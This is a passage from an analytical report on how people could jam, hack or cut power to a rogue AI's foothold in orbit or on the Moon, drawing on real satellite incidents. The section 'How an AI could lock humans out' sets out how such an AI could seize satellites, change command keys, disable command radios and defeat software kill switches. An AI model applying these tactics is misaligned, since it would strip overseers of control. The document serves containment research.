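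Secrecy makes the American record harder to judge. Kari Bingen, who directs CSIS's work on space security, said at the think tank's May panel that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had spoken publicly of "space effects" in the operations against Venezuela and Iran. Officials did not explain what these were. They claimed space superiority over Iran, but Samson doubted this because Iran could still get satellite images from Russia and China. If the United States did interfere with any of Iran's roughly 14 satellites, the public record does not show how or for how long.

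### Why a foothold would be a different target

In both Ukraine and Iran, jammers blocked a satellite service for users in one territory. To isolate a rogue AI's foothold in space, humans would have to block a spacecraft's command link everywhere, for as long as the foothold lasted.

The interference in Iran was aimed mostly, if not entirely, at terminals on the ground rather than the satellites, according to The Washington Times (2026). Rashidi described disruption of users' traffic on both the uplink and the downlink, but SpaceX could still control its satellites from stations in other countries. A satellite that lost contact with users in Tehran was over another country a few minutes later.

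The jamming of Telstar 12 in 2003 comes closer, because the jammer sent noise to a receiver on the satellite, but the satellite's owner kept control of it. The attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022 was a hack, and its effects were also on the ground.

A future precedent may involve ICEYE, a Finnish company whose radar satellites supply images to Ukraine. At the same panel, Clayton Swope, also of CSIS, described five Russian satellites launched in April 2026, four of which had just moved into the same orbital plane as one of ICEYE's. He wondered whether they would try electronic warfare but reported no interference. A much better test would be a jammer that stayed close to another country's satellite and cut off its commands for weeks. There is no public example of this, but that is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because governments and satellite operators might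 keep such an attack secret.

In both countries SpaceX, the constellation's operator, fought the jammers, and a rogue AI in control of Case A would take its place. The AI could rewrite its own software at least as fast as SpaceX did. It would also control the operator's power to refuse service, which is the most precise tool for cutting people off. Without using jammers, SpaceX disabled 2,500 terminals near suspected scam compounds (Uren) and worked with Ukraine to stop Russian troops from using Starlink (Samson and Brett).

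Partial jamming would also be worth less against a rogue AI than it was to Iran. Iran's government wanted to stop people from organising and sending out videos, so it was enough to slow most connections and frighten other users, while police searched homes for terminals. A foothold in space may need only one contact. If Iran had silenced 99% of the 50,000 terminals in the country, 500 would still have worked.

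Starlink is harder to jam than Case A would be. A Starlink user can usually switch between several satellites, while a contact trying to reach one of Case A's 300 satellites might have only a few in range or, for much of the day, none. Jammers would therefore have fewer paths to block in Case A, though they would still have to cover the whole planet.

Iran had far more success with the network it controlled. Traffic to the outside world ran through state-controlled gateways, and the authorities almost stopped it in a little over two hours (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*). The second shutdown lasted 86 days (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026, *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*). The closest equivalent against a foothold would be to take over the ground stations it uses, which would work only until the AI found a station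 or helper that humans did not control.

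## Cyber attack on ground systems and spacecraft software

Humans could take over the ground stations that a foothold uses, either by sending in the police or by hacking them. Hacking might also reach the control centre behind the stations and the software on the spacecraft. Hacking can be much more precise than jamming, because one accepted command could switch off a transmitter or shut down the AI chips. But it works only while the spacecraft, or a computer connected to it, accepts messages from outside.

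### The parts that humans could attack

Easttom (2026) divides a satellite system into a space segment, a ground segment and the links between them. The ground segment includes control centres, antennas and the systems that manage cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers that let a satellite check that a command comes from its owner. Attackers can also get in through user terminals and the companies that supply parts and software. Most of these targets are on Earth, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Space Infrastructure's Biggest Cyber Risk Never Leaves the Ground* points out, and intruders can break into many of them as they would any company's network.

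| Part | What access could give humans | How the AI could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Control centre | The power to send valid commands to every satellite | Change the keys |
| Ground station | The AI's traffic, and the chance to block or alter it | Encrypt the traffic or use another station |
| User terminal | The location of the AI's contacts on Earth | Have very few contacts |
| Supplier | A way in that exists before launch, or one hidden in an update | Refuse updates |
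| On-board software | Direct control of the spacecraft | Fix the flaw or stop listening |

A government could seize a control centre on its own territory, along with its keys, so it wouldn't need to hack it. Hacking would matter more if the centre were in a country that refused to help, if nobody knew who ran it, or if a raid would warn the AI too early.

Attacking through suppliers would require humans to act before the AI had a foothold in space. Infosecurity Magazine describes a scenario from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in which someone plugs a USB drive into a satellite during assembly or transport. A government could build in this kind of access with the manufacturer's help. A rogue AI could use the same route to get its own software on board.

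Attacks on space organisations are common, but the counts depend on definitions. *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025* (Poirier, 2026) found 407 cyber operations that year in Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources, so the count depends partly on what hackers chose to post. *Space systems as targets and tools for cyberattacks* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2026) reports slightly more than a hundred recorded attacks between 1957 and the early 2020s, but notes that other sources count thousands or tens of thousands a year. Some of those counts include jamming, eavesdropping and the misuse of user equipment.

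Breaking into a space agency's office computers is also much easier than breaking into its spacecraft. In 1987 it emerged that a group of West German computer enthusiasts had been inside a NASA network for at least three months, with access to 135 computers. The Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey describes major breaches of the European Space Agency's computer systems. Neither case is evidence that the intruders could command a satellite.

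### The attack on Viasat

The best-documented attack on a satellite service took place as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It hit the network of KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband to more than 100,000 customers in Europe and the Middle East. The American company Viasat owned the satellite, and Skylogic, a subsidiary of the European operator Eutelsat, ran the part of the network that the attackers targeted.

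At 5 p.m. local time on 23 February, intruders tried to log in to the VPN of a management centre in Turin, the gateway through which staff reach its internal network from outside. After several failed attempts they got in, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, which reports a talk by Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, and a US National Security Agency official. How they did so is still unclear. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) attributed the breach to a misconfigured VPN appliance, but in the later talk Colaluca said the company still didn't know how the intruders had first gained access. He ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw, and said that Viasat had considered an insider. Slowik (2024), in *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments*, thinks they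 may have had valid login details that someone had captured.

Once inside, the intruders reached a server that recorded how many modems were online and another that sent files to them. Viasat reported that they then sent commands to a large number of home modems at once, which overwrote key data in the modems' memory. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Max van Amerongen, researchers at the security company SentinelOne, doubted that ordinary management commands could do this. In *AcidRain*, they described a program that someone had uploaded from Italy to a public malware database on 15 March. The program overwrites a modem's files and storage and then restarts the device, which no longer works. Viasat later confirmed that their analysis matched its own findings.

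Modems had been gradually dropping off the network. Then, starting at about 04:15 UTC on 24 February, large numbers across Europe dropped off within 45 minutes. This was about twelve hours after the intruders first tried the VPN.

A second attack overlapped with the first. At 03:02 UTC, about ten minutes after Vladimir Putin announced the invasion, modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with traffic, which made it hard for others to stay online. When staff forced these modems off, new ones took over. Colaluca described the flood as a second wave that kept customers from reconnecting when they tried to restore their modems, but Viasat's timeline puts its start before most of the modems failed. After the company found a defence, the attackers switched to knocking out chosen terminals one by one, and changed their method again as the defenders adapted.

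Slowik infers from the different methods that at least two teams took part, perhaps under the same command but without coordinating. The flooding continued on and off for about two weeks. The United States and European governments blamed Russia in May 2022, and EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident* attributes the attack to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and probably to the GRU's hacking group Sandworm.

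The wiping attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline, and thousands of them never came back. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The best-known side effect was that operators lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. The turbines kept turning automatically, although some reports, including The Record's, say they malfunctioned. Accounts usually place all of them in Germany, but Slowik gives only undisclosed locations in central Europe. The turbines had about 11 GW of capacity, and Germany's information security office found no effect on the grid because the grid operators had other means of communication.

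Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully within several days. A factory reset could restore a wiped modem, and some modems recovered through over-the-air updates. For many customers a new modem was quicker, and by 30 March 2022 Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 to its distributors. It later moved the service to new infrastructure and was still fending off attacks in 2023. EuRepoC calls the attack the most disruptive cyber operation of the war but judges that it had little effect on the conventional military campaign.

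The attackers disabled equipment in people's homes. Viasat found no evidence that they had compromised or impaired the KA-SAT satellite or its supporting ground infrastructure, and its airline and government customers on the same satellite kept their service.

An AI running on the satellites in Case A would have no home customers, so copying the attack directly would achieve nothing. Slowik describes a more relevant variant, in which intruders break into the systems that control the spacecraft and send malicious commands or updates through them. A wiped satellite would be much harder to restore than a wiped modem, since nobody could deliver a replacement. The AI might reinstall the software from a neighbouring satellite by laser link, but only if enough of the damaged satellite's software survived to receive it.

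Public confirmation of such attacks can take years. Ukraine attacked Dozor-Teleport, a Russian satellite communications provider, in 2023, but confirmation came only in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *10 Defining Moments in Cybersecurity and Space in 2025*. That attack, too, targeted a service provider and is not known to have harmed a satellite.

### Trials on real satellites and published flaws

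Hackers have got into real satellites with the owners' permission. Hack-A-Sat, an American hacking contest, held its 2023 final on Moonlighter, a small satellite that the US government had put in orbit for the purpose. In the same year the European Space Agency let a team from the French company Thales attack OPS-SAT, a small test satellite. The team ran its own code on board and altered images the satellite sent to Earth, while the agency kept overall control. In both trials the hackers started with a connection to the satellite, and a rogue AI would try hardest to deny attackers that connection.

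*SatBleed* (Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the connection itself. It examines the command radios that three suppliers sell for small satellites, which are typically the only way to control the spacecraft. The most serious flaw was in a GomSpace radio. GomSpace uses the same module in the satellite and the ground station, so someone who imitates the satellite can get the ground station to reveal the key it uses to sign commands.

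Planta and colleagues confirmed the flaw on laboratory equipment, without attacking any satellite in orbit. They studied public recordings of signals from 64 active missions that appear to use the radio, and inferred that 28 were probably vulnerable to takeover. They consider this a lower bound because they left out missions whose signals were encrypted or compressed. The estimate still rests on assumptions about the operators' ground equipment and software versions. GomSpace acknowledged the flaws and plans fixes for its next generation and some current models.

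The programs operators use to send commands have flaws too. In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Cycode disclosed one in AIT-GUI, an open-source NASA tool for controlling spacecraft and instruments. Its web server required no password, and a malicious page open in an operator's browser could control it, according to 24tv.ua's *У космічних апаратів NASA знайшли критичну вразливість*. The developers fixed the flaw, but NASA shelved the tool after a second security fix, the space-security conference CYSAT reported. CYSAT also reported in November that the ground software for F Prime, another NASA system, still had no login. At the Black Hat conference in 2025, the company VisionSpace demonstrated flaws in satellite control and ground-station software, and argued that exploiting them is easier and cheaper than using an anti-satellite weapon (Red Hot Cyber's *Satellites Under Hackers'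 Control* (2025)).

On-board software has been harder to study as a whole because companies rarely publish theirs. In *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems*, Idan, Cohen Galor and colleagues (2026) ran automated scanners over 126 public projects and found 2,827 possible weaknesses in 92 of them. Nearly half were in the on-board computer, command-handling and flight software. But more than half of the total came from a single tool that checks C and C++ code for many kinds of errors, and they did not establish that anyone could exploit the weaknesses on a real mission.

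Much satellite traffic is also unencrypted. The Secure World Foundation's latest survey lists geostationary communications satellites that don't encrypt their data as a problem, and Slowik notes that many links carry data in the clear. Reading a satellite's traffic doesn't necessarily let an attacker command it, although a recorded command may be useful if the satellite would accept it again. A capable AI would encrypt everything, so this weakness would help humans only in the first hours, if at all.

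Most of this evidence concerns small, cheap satellites. SpaceX's user terminals suggest that a well-funded company can protect its hardware much better. In 2026 Darknavy, a security team from Singapore and Shanghai, gained full control of the newest Starlink terminal, according to Mediasat's *Исследователи заявили о полном взломе терминала Starlink Standard Actuated* (2026). Software methods were not enough, so the team had to take the terminal apart and attack its electronics, which nobody can do to a satellite 550 km up. If SpaceX protects its data-centre satellites as well as its terminals, Case A would be a much harder target than the small satellites in these studies.

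The published flaws may therefore be more useful to a rogue AI seeking its first satellites than to humans trying to get them back.

### Whether anyone has taken over a spacecraft

No lasting hostile takeover of a spacecraft has been publicly confirmed. In 2024, Slowik described hacking to subvert a spacecraft's command systems as "unobserved to date". Two years later, Planta and colleagues showed that many satellites were probably open to takeover, but they did not report any actual takeovers.

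Intruders have also taken over a satellite's signal, which is much easier than taking control of the spacecraft. In April 1986 John MacDougall, an engineer at a Florida company that sent data up to satellites, pointed its antenna at a satellite that carried the television channel HBO. He overrode a film with a written protest against the channel's prices. An HBO engineer raised the power of HBO's signal, MacDougall raised his, and the engineer gave up for fear of damaging the satellite. The protest stayed on screen for a few minutes, but MacDougall never had control of the spacecraft.

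The record is probably incomplete. Infosecurity Magazine notes that operators routinely log incidents as anomalies, that contractors handle some of them discreetly, and that governments classify those involving military systems. A brief intrusion could easily go unreported in one of these ways. A long takeover would be harder to hide, at least for a satellite with paying customers, so the lack of a known case is stronger evidence that none has happened.

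A wrong command can end a mission, as when the Soviet probe Phobos 1 was lost in 1988 after an operator left out a hyphen. Nobody has publicly shown that an outsider can get a satellite to accept a mission-ending command against the will of whoever controls it.

### How an AI could lock humans out

A rogue AI that controls a satellite's main computer could begin by changing the radio's keys, so that nobody on Earth has the new ones. On the GomSpace radio, the safe way for an operator to change a key is to send the new one, encrypted, to the main computer, which then passes it to the radio over the internal network. The AI could send the radio a new key over that network itself. This would be easy on all three of the radios that Planta and colleagues studied, because none of them requires authentication for commands from inside the satellite.

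The AI could also repair its software faster than human operators do. Idan and colleagues explain that flaws present at launch may stay for years because contact with a satellite is intermittent, the uplink is narrow, and engineers have to test each change at length on the ground. Operators sometimes decide that an update is riskier than the flaw. An on-board AI would need no uplink, and it could try a change on one of the 300 satellites in Case A before copying it to the rest. A faulty radio update can cut off a satellite for good, but the AI would still have the other 299.

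The AI could remove software features as well as fix flaws in them. A commercial satellite has software for customers, billing and remote maintenance, any of which may contain a flaw. A satellite that only has to run a model, stay in orbit and communicate with nearby satellites needs much less software.

Finally, the AI could switch off its satellites' command radios. Human operators can't do this because they would lose control of the satellite, but an AI on board doesn't need commands from the ground. If it still wanted tracking data and better models from Earth, it could have one satellite receive everything and a separate computer inspect each file before the other satellites get it.

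Humans could still attack through any new model the AI accepted. A large model can't be checked line by line as tracking data can, and its supplier could have trained it to misbehave later. An AI that took this risk seriously would refuse new models and stay at its present level of capability, which would itself be a success for the humans.

The satellites' similarity would also help an attacker who got into one of them. Planta and colleagues describe a hypothetical "space worm", a program that uses the same flaw to spread from satellite to satellite. In Case A the laser links could carry the worm to all 300, but they could also carry the AI's repair, so the result would depend on which spread first. Removing the worm might be difficult, because a satellite's recovery systems are designed to handle accidents rather than attacks. Planta and colleagues think it is almost impossible to reset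 a satellite after an intruder has compromised one of its components. The original owners would face the same difficulty if the AI were the intruder.

### Which side would be the better hacker

An AI that had seized a few hundred satellites would probably have hacked them despite the people defending them, so humans might not be able to beat it by hacking back.

AI has been helping both attackers and defenders of space systems for some time. *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, published by Space.com no later than March 2026, reports that researchers use AI to find unknown flaws so that operators can fix them. In the article, Poirier said that OpenAI and Microsoft revealed in 2024 that a Russian hacking group was using language models to research satellite communications. She added that AI had greatly shortened the time it takes to exploit a known flaw, but she knew of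 no AI-enabled attack on a space system. Andrzej Olchawa of VisionSpace said that a person once had to study thousands of pages to interpret a spacecraft's telemetry and commands, but can now have a language model write the necessary software.

Researchers at CR14, an Estonian cybersecurity centre, told Space.com that an AI-led attack could wreak havoc in orbit within as little as two years. This is the judgement of a few experts, who didn't publish a calculation behind it. But AI systems have become better at hacking since then, so the lack of an attack so far is little reassurance.

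In a fight over a foothold, humans would be the attackers, reversing the usual positions. An attacker normally needs only one weak point, while a defender has to protect them all. With help from the manufacturer's engineers, humans could take apart an identical satellite kept on the ground, read its design documents and look for flaws with far more computing power than Case A's 21,600 GPUs, perhaps aided by AI built to hunt other AI. The AI would have its own code, constant access to the machine and the ability to make changes without consulting anyone.

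The AI's biggest advantage is speed. The intruders at Viasat took about twelve hours from their first login attempt to the mass failure of the modems, on a network whose operators didn't know it was under attack. An AI might change the keys on 300 linked satellites in minutes. After a takeover, humans would probably be too late to break in unless they already had access or found a flaw in something the AI couldn't alter.

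### What the AI could not change

According to Infosecurity Magazine, a satellite's hardware is essentially frozen at launch, often for a decade or more. The AI can write software to work around a design fault in a chip, but it can't replace the chip. A lock that engineers deliberately build into the hardware is equally permanent.

The most useful safeguard may be a physical separation between a satellite's platform, which handles power, steering and commands, and its payload, which does the satellite's work. Planta and colleagues note that on some satellites the two are completely separate, with only simple control voltages between them, while on others they are so closely integrated that there is no visible boundary. In Case A, the payload would be the rack of AI chips. If an AI model running on the rack turned against its operators and the platform were separate, humans with the command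 keys could cut the rack's power, and the AI could not stop them from inside. If the AI had instead broken in through the control centre, it would control the platform too.

Security depends on the type of key as well as who holds it. With a shared secret, the satellite and the ground station store the same key, so an AI that can read the satellite's memory can copy the key and forge the owner's commands. With public-key signatures, the satellite stores only the public key, which checks commands, while the private key, which signs them, stays on Earth. An AI on board couldn't forge commands with the public key, but it could replace that key with one of its own unless the manufacturer had burned it into a chip that can't be rewritten.

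The same technique can protect software. A computer with secure boot checks a signature each time it starts and refuses to run anything that lacks a valid one. Two of the three radios that Planta and colleagues examined had no such check. The third, an open-source design, did. They found a way to send it unauthorised commands, but an attacker could not install lasting software on it because it accepts only signed updates. A check can also be inadequate. CYSAT reports an American government advisory that a reaction wheel, a device that turns a satellite, would run unsigned software if an attacker had physical access to it.

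Secure boot would be less of an obstacle to a rogue AI than to an ordinary hacker. It checks a machine's basic software, but a language model is a file of numbers that the approved software loads and runs. To stop an intruder's model, the hardware would have to check that file too, and an approved model that turned out to be dangerous would still pass.

Planta and colleagues propose that each device also check the commands it carries out. A thruster, for example, could accept only signed instructions that are valid once or for a short time. If the signing key stayed on Earth, an AI in control of the main computer couldn't move the satellite, even to dodge debris or a pursuer. This lock would be a burden in normal use, because SpaceX's satellites already avoid collisions on their own and an operator would probably not want to approve each manoeuvre from the ground.

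Under Article 22 of the International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, satellites must already carry devices that stop their transmissions immediately on command when the regulations require it. The rule is meant to end interference with other users, so it requires much less than a shutdown. It doesn't cover lasers, and a satellite that has stopped transmitting can go on computing. It also doesn't require the manufacturer to put the device beyond the reach of on-board software, so an AI that controls the radio can delete the device if it is only code.

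The GomSpace radio shows how weak a limit in software would be. By default, it won't start transmitting while it detects another signal above a certain strength, so a weak jammer can silence it. An AI that controlled the radio could presumably change that setting. A separate receiver with its own permanent key, wired to the transmitter's power supply, would be harder to defeat, because the AI would need tools or a robot arm to remove it. If the receiver were wired to the AI chips as well, it would be the kind of kill switch that Leicht wants.

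No general rule requires companies to build satellites this way. The engineering association IEEE approved a design standard for secure satellites in March 2026, but compliance is voluntary and its companion on security controls was still unpublished in November, according to CYSAT. Also in March 2026, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on low-orbit satellite communications, which calls for monitoring, logging and intrusion detection. These measures might detect an AI as it breaks in, but they wouldn't remove it.

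Locks of this kind would also become less effective as a foothold began to build its own equipment, since a radio made on the Moon would not contain a key from Earth. But as long as the factory in Case B imported its chips, every computer it built would contain whatever the chipmakers on Earth had put in them.

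## Disabling a foothold's power supply without destroying it

Without electricity, a spacecraft's chips, radio and heaters shut off, and the wheels that turn the spacecraft slow down. Jamming leaves an on-board AI running, and the effects of a hack may last only until the AI repairs its software, but a power cut stops the AI itself.

A blockade can't cut off sunlight, so humans would have to interfere with the equipment that collects, stores or uses the power. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from accidents in which operators did to their own spacecraft roughly what an attacker would want to do to a foothold.

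### How a spacecraft keeps its power

Solar panels produce half their power when turned 60 degrees away from the Sun and none when edge-on to it. A spacecraft points itself with spinning wheels or small gas jets, which usually aim its antenna too. On the Viking 1 orbiter at Mars, the gas kept the panels pointed at the Sun and the antenna at Earth, according to *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission. JPL switched the orbiter off in August 1980 because the gas was about to run out.

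Batteries power the satellite in darkness. Even in a dawn-dusk orbit at 550 km, a satellite passes through the Earth's shadow during about three months of the year, for up to 22 minutes per orbit. If the rack of AI chips on a Case A satellite draws 100 kW, which is probably low for 72 of the newest GPUs, running it through the longest shadow takes about 36 kWh, or 180 kg of batteries that store 200 Wh/kg.

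If the panels then lost the Sun for good, a full battery of that size would run the whole rack for another 22 minutes, or a single GPU for about a day. The AI would have to shut down most of its computing just when it needed to solve a problem. But a simple program that finds the Sun and turns the panels back toward it needs very little power, and a careful AI would keep one running separately.

Heat control is another weak point, because a satellite can get rid of heat only by radiating it away. Forethought estimates that lightweight radiators could shed 170 to 360 W per kilogram, so a 100 kW rack would need roughly 280 to 590 kg of them. A radiator at 60°C gives off at most about 700 W per square metre from each side, while full sunlight delivers nearly 1,400 W per square metre to a side facing the Sun. An attacker who turned the radiators towards the Sun could therefore force the chips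 to slow down or stop. This would be much less effective against the radiators in Forethought's estimate, which have coatings that reflect most sunlight.

An attacker could also drain the batteries by leaving equipment on. The Russian probe Phobos-Grunt, which got stuck in Earth orbit in 2011, quickly emptied its batteries by leaving its main radio on after a communication session, according to the official investigation described in Scientific American's *Controversy Surrounds Russia's Claim that Cosmic Rays Caused Mars Mission Failure*. On an AI satellite, the largest load is the AI, which would presumably notice the drain.

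### Phobos 1 and Viking 1

The Soviet Mars probe Phobos 1 was lost after a typing error left it without power. On 29 August 1988, controllers sent it a software upload with one wrong character. According to The Space Review's *Planetary orbit insertion failures (part 2)*, the error switched off the system that controlled the probe's orientation, a step meant only for ground tests. The operating system had no safeguard against it. The solar panels drifted away from the Sun, and the batteries drained.

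Controllers found out only on 2 September, when the probe missed a scheduled communication session. Three weeks later Roald Sagdeev, the director of Moscow's Cosmic Research Institute, still thought the batteries had a few days of energy left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). He could not check, because the antennas no longer pointed at Earth. Humans who turned a foothold away from the Sun might also struggle to tell when its power had run out.

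Phobos 1 accepted the faulty upload, and nothing on board could undo the damage. An AI in control of a satellite would probably reject such an upload, and if it didn't, it could correct the satellite's pointing within minutes. The accident is therefore good evidence that one accepted command can cut the power, but weak evidence that the power would stay off if an AI on board were trying to restore it.

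Viking 1's lander on Mars was powered by two radioisotope generators, which turn the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity, so it did not depend on sunlight. It also had batteries that were wearing out. On 19 November 1982 controllers sent new charging instructions to make the batteries last longer, and the expected reply never came. Mudgway (1983) explains in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that engineers had written the instructions into the part of the memory that held the antenna's pointing data. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna, so the mistake disrupted communication in both directions.

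The team calculated where the antenna was now pointing and sent commands with an 80 kW transmitter, which should have been strong enough to be received through the antenna's sidelobes. In February 1983 it sent batches of 30 commands every 20 minutes. None of this worked, and the team gave up in March. It never found out whether the pointing error was the only fault or whether low voltage had also switched off the computer.

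In April 1983 JPL still thought Viking Lander 1 might be operating. Engineers planned to listen on 5 May for a transmission that the lander could start without a command, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983). They had expected its generators to become too weak for transmissions by 1996, so it may have had years of power left. The loss of contact with Viking 1 shows that silence would not prove that a nuclear-powered foothold had stopped operating.

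### Galaxy 15

Galaxy 15, a television satellite 36,000 km up, is the closest precedent for a spacecraft that keeps working while its owner can't control it. On 5 April 2010 it stopped responding to commands from its operator, Intelsat, but it kept relaying signals at full power as it drifted towards other satellites. Intelsat sent it between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without success, SpaceNews reported in May. According to The Space Review, the fault didn't affect the systems that kept its antennas pointed at Earth and its solar panels pointed at the Sun, so the satellite still had all its power.

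On 3 May Intelsat sent Galaxy 15 stronger signals for about 30 minutes, designed to make its power system malfunction and shut down the transmitters. The attempt failed, and Intelsat could not easily repeat it because strong signals might have harmed neighbouring satellites. Other operators had to move their satellites out of the way instead. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) counts 15 such manoeuvres between May and December.

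Engineers then waited for the satellite to run out of power. Its steering wheels were slowly accumulating momentum, and once they reached their limit, the satellite would be unable to keep its panels pointed at the Sun. Intelsat expected this in late July or early August, but it happened in mid-December. Time in the Earth's shadow had slowed the process, according to Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites' broadcasting ability* (2010). By then the draining battery had shut down 95% of the electrical payload, TV Technology's *Galaxy 15 Successfully Rebooted* reports. On 23 December the battery ran out completely, the panels drifted back into sunlight and the satellite restarted. It began accepting commands again 262 days after the fault, and *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* (Clark, 2010) says Intelsat hoped to return it to service.

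Waiting would not work against a rogue AI, which could use thrusters to take momentum off the wheels, as operators do routinely. But the restart after a complete loss of power cleared a fault that up to 200,000 commands had failed to clear, and the software still recognised Intelsat as the owner.

### What happens when the power returns

A restart would help humans only if the software that came back still accepted their commands. If the AI had replaced the stored software, the satellite would load the AI's version when sunlight next reached the panels. If a startup program and the owner's key were burned into the hardware, each power loss would give humans a chance to retake the satellite. In Case A they would also have to stop the neighbouring satellites from reinstalling the AI by laser link.

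Spacecraft can survive long blackouts. In June 1998, errors by ground controllers sent SOHO, a solar observatory 1.5 million km from Earth, into a spin that turned its solar panels away from the Sun. NASA and ESA's *SOHO Mission Interruption* found no fault on the spacecraft. Engineers calculated that in about 90 days the panels would face the Sun again for about half of each spin, because a freely spinning object keeps its axis fixed in space while the Sun's direction relative to that axis changes as the spacecraft orbits.

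The team transmitted to SOHO for twelve hours a day and got a reply on 3 August, after 39 days. By late September the spacecraft was fully operational, according to NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue* (2013). All twelve of its instruments still worked after going through temperatures from −120°C to 100°C.

IMAGE, a NASA satellite that studied the Earth's magnetic field, was silent for much longer. It stopped transmitting at the end of 2005, probably after its power supply tripped. NASA hoped that a long eclipse in 2007 would drain the battery and restart the satellite, but it stayed silent. In January 2018 an amateur radio astronomer, Scott Tilley, picked up IMAGE's signal. American Scientist's *Satellite Lost and Found* says that a later eclipse, between 2014 and 2016, had probably reset the satellite, and that NASA found its battery fully charged.

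Turning a foothold's solar panels away from the Sun once would therefore cut its power temporarily, for an unknown length of time. Humans would have to keep watching the foothold, and either repeat the attack or use the blackout to disable it permanently.

### The lunar night

On most of the Moon, night lasts 354 hours, half of the 29.5-day lunar day. Supplying 1 kW for that long takes 354 kWh, and batteries that store 200 Wh/kg would weigh 1,770 kg. Keeping a fifth of the charge in reserve to protect the batteries would raise that to about 2,200 kg.

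For Case B, the 100-tonne factory at the lunar south pole, 10 tonnes of batteries would supply less than 6 kW through a night of that length. A 100 kW rack would need 177 tonnes of batteries, more than the whole factory weighs. The AI could instead hibernate on 50 W, enough for a clock, a receiver and a little heating, which would require only about 90 kg of batteries. NASA's Phoenix lander on Mars did something similar involuntarily in 2008. It ran out of power every afternoon or evening and restarted once its panels were back in sunlight, according to SatNews' *Lack Of Sun Weakening Phoenix Lander* (2008).

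Hibernation would roughly halve the factory's working time and give humans a predictable two weeks in which the AI on the site could not respond. They might land a robot then to disconnect the factory's panels, although the robot would have to survive the same night, and copies of the AI elsewhere could still be watching.

### Sunlit ridges and reactors

A polar site can avoid most of the long night. The Moon's axis is tilted by only about 1.5 degrees, so at the poles the Sun circles close to the horizon, and some high ridges are in sunlight for most of the year. If the longest dark spell on such a ridge were 72 hours, each kilowatt of power would need 360 kg of batteries. But the choice of ridge matters a great deal. NASA requires its planned south-pole reactor to withstand at least 14.75 days of darkness, the same 354 hours as the long night, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Seeks 20-Kilowatt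 Reactor Design for a Future Moon Base* (2026).

The polar Sun is so low that a screen 10 m high on level ground would cast a shadow at least 380 m long. The poles are the only place where humans could conceivably cut off a foothold's sunlight, by shading its panels with such screens. But the Sun moves all the way round the horizon each month, so they would need screens on every side, and the AI could raise its panels on taller masts.

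A reactor removes the problem, because it runs in the dark and needs no new fuel for years. No reactor is operating on the Moon. On 23 November, Lam (2026) announced in *NASA Seeks Partners to Design First Nuclear Reactor for the Moon* that NASA wants companies to design and test Lunar Reactor-1, which would produce 20 kW for at least five years and be ready for launch by 2030. A solar plant would need about 35 tonnes of batteries to supply the same power through a 354-hour night. Yet 20 kW would run only about 14 of the 72 GPUs in a 100 kW rack, with nothing left for the factory.

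NASA's plans for a Moon reactor have changed repeatedly. Its 2022 contracts called for 40 kW for ten years, and in August 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting head, demanded 100 kW, according to Freedom Bunker's *NASA Opens Moon Reactor Bidding As Guggenheim Sees Upside In BWXT* (2026). Lockheed Martin argued this February that starting at that size would make the programme riskier. The first phase now pays for a preliminary design and a test unit with an electric heater in place of nuclear fuel, and allows 18 months for the hardware tests, which leaves little time before 2030.

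The programme has political backing. El Cronista's *NASA wants a nuclear reactor on the moon by 2030* reports that an executive order of December 2025 called for reactors on the Moon and in orbit, and that NASA and the US Department of Energy agreed in January 2026 to develop one. It also describes a 1959 US Army plan for a lunar base with four reactors by 1966, which never got past the feasibility stage.

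A reactor still has to get rid of heat. If it turned a quarter of its heat into 20 kW of electricity, it would have to shed the other 60 kW through its radiators, and its control system would have to reduce power if the radiators stopped working. The reactor also needs a cable to whatever it supplies, and a robot could disconnect that cable. The first reactors will come from Earth, so their makers could build in a kill switch.

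### Lasers and microwaves

Lasers and microwave beams could affect a foothold's power supply without access to its software. A strong microwave beam can induce currents that make a circuit reset or burn out, and a laser can overheat a panel. The Secure World Foundation reports that France and Germany have expressed interest in lasers that would disable satellites without destroying them, but that doesn't mean either country has a working weapon.

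Intelsat's attempt to shut down Galaxy 15 is the closest of these accidents to a deliberate test. It used radio signals for half an hour, and its failure is little evidence of what a purpose-built weapon could do. If a beam only caused a reset, the AI's software might start again, as already described.

### Which foothold is easiest to starve of power

The three cases differ enormously in how much darkness they have to survive.

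| Foothold | Longest regular darkness | Batteries needed per kW |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, dawn-dusk orbit at 550 km | 22 minutes | 2 kg |
| Case B, most of the Moon | 354 hours | 1,770 kg |
| Case B, well-lit polar ridge | 72 hours (assumed) | 360 kg |
| Case B, with a reactor | Irrelevant | None for the night |
| Case C, asteroid that rotates as fast as Bennu | 2.2 hours | 11 kg |

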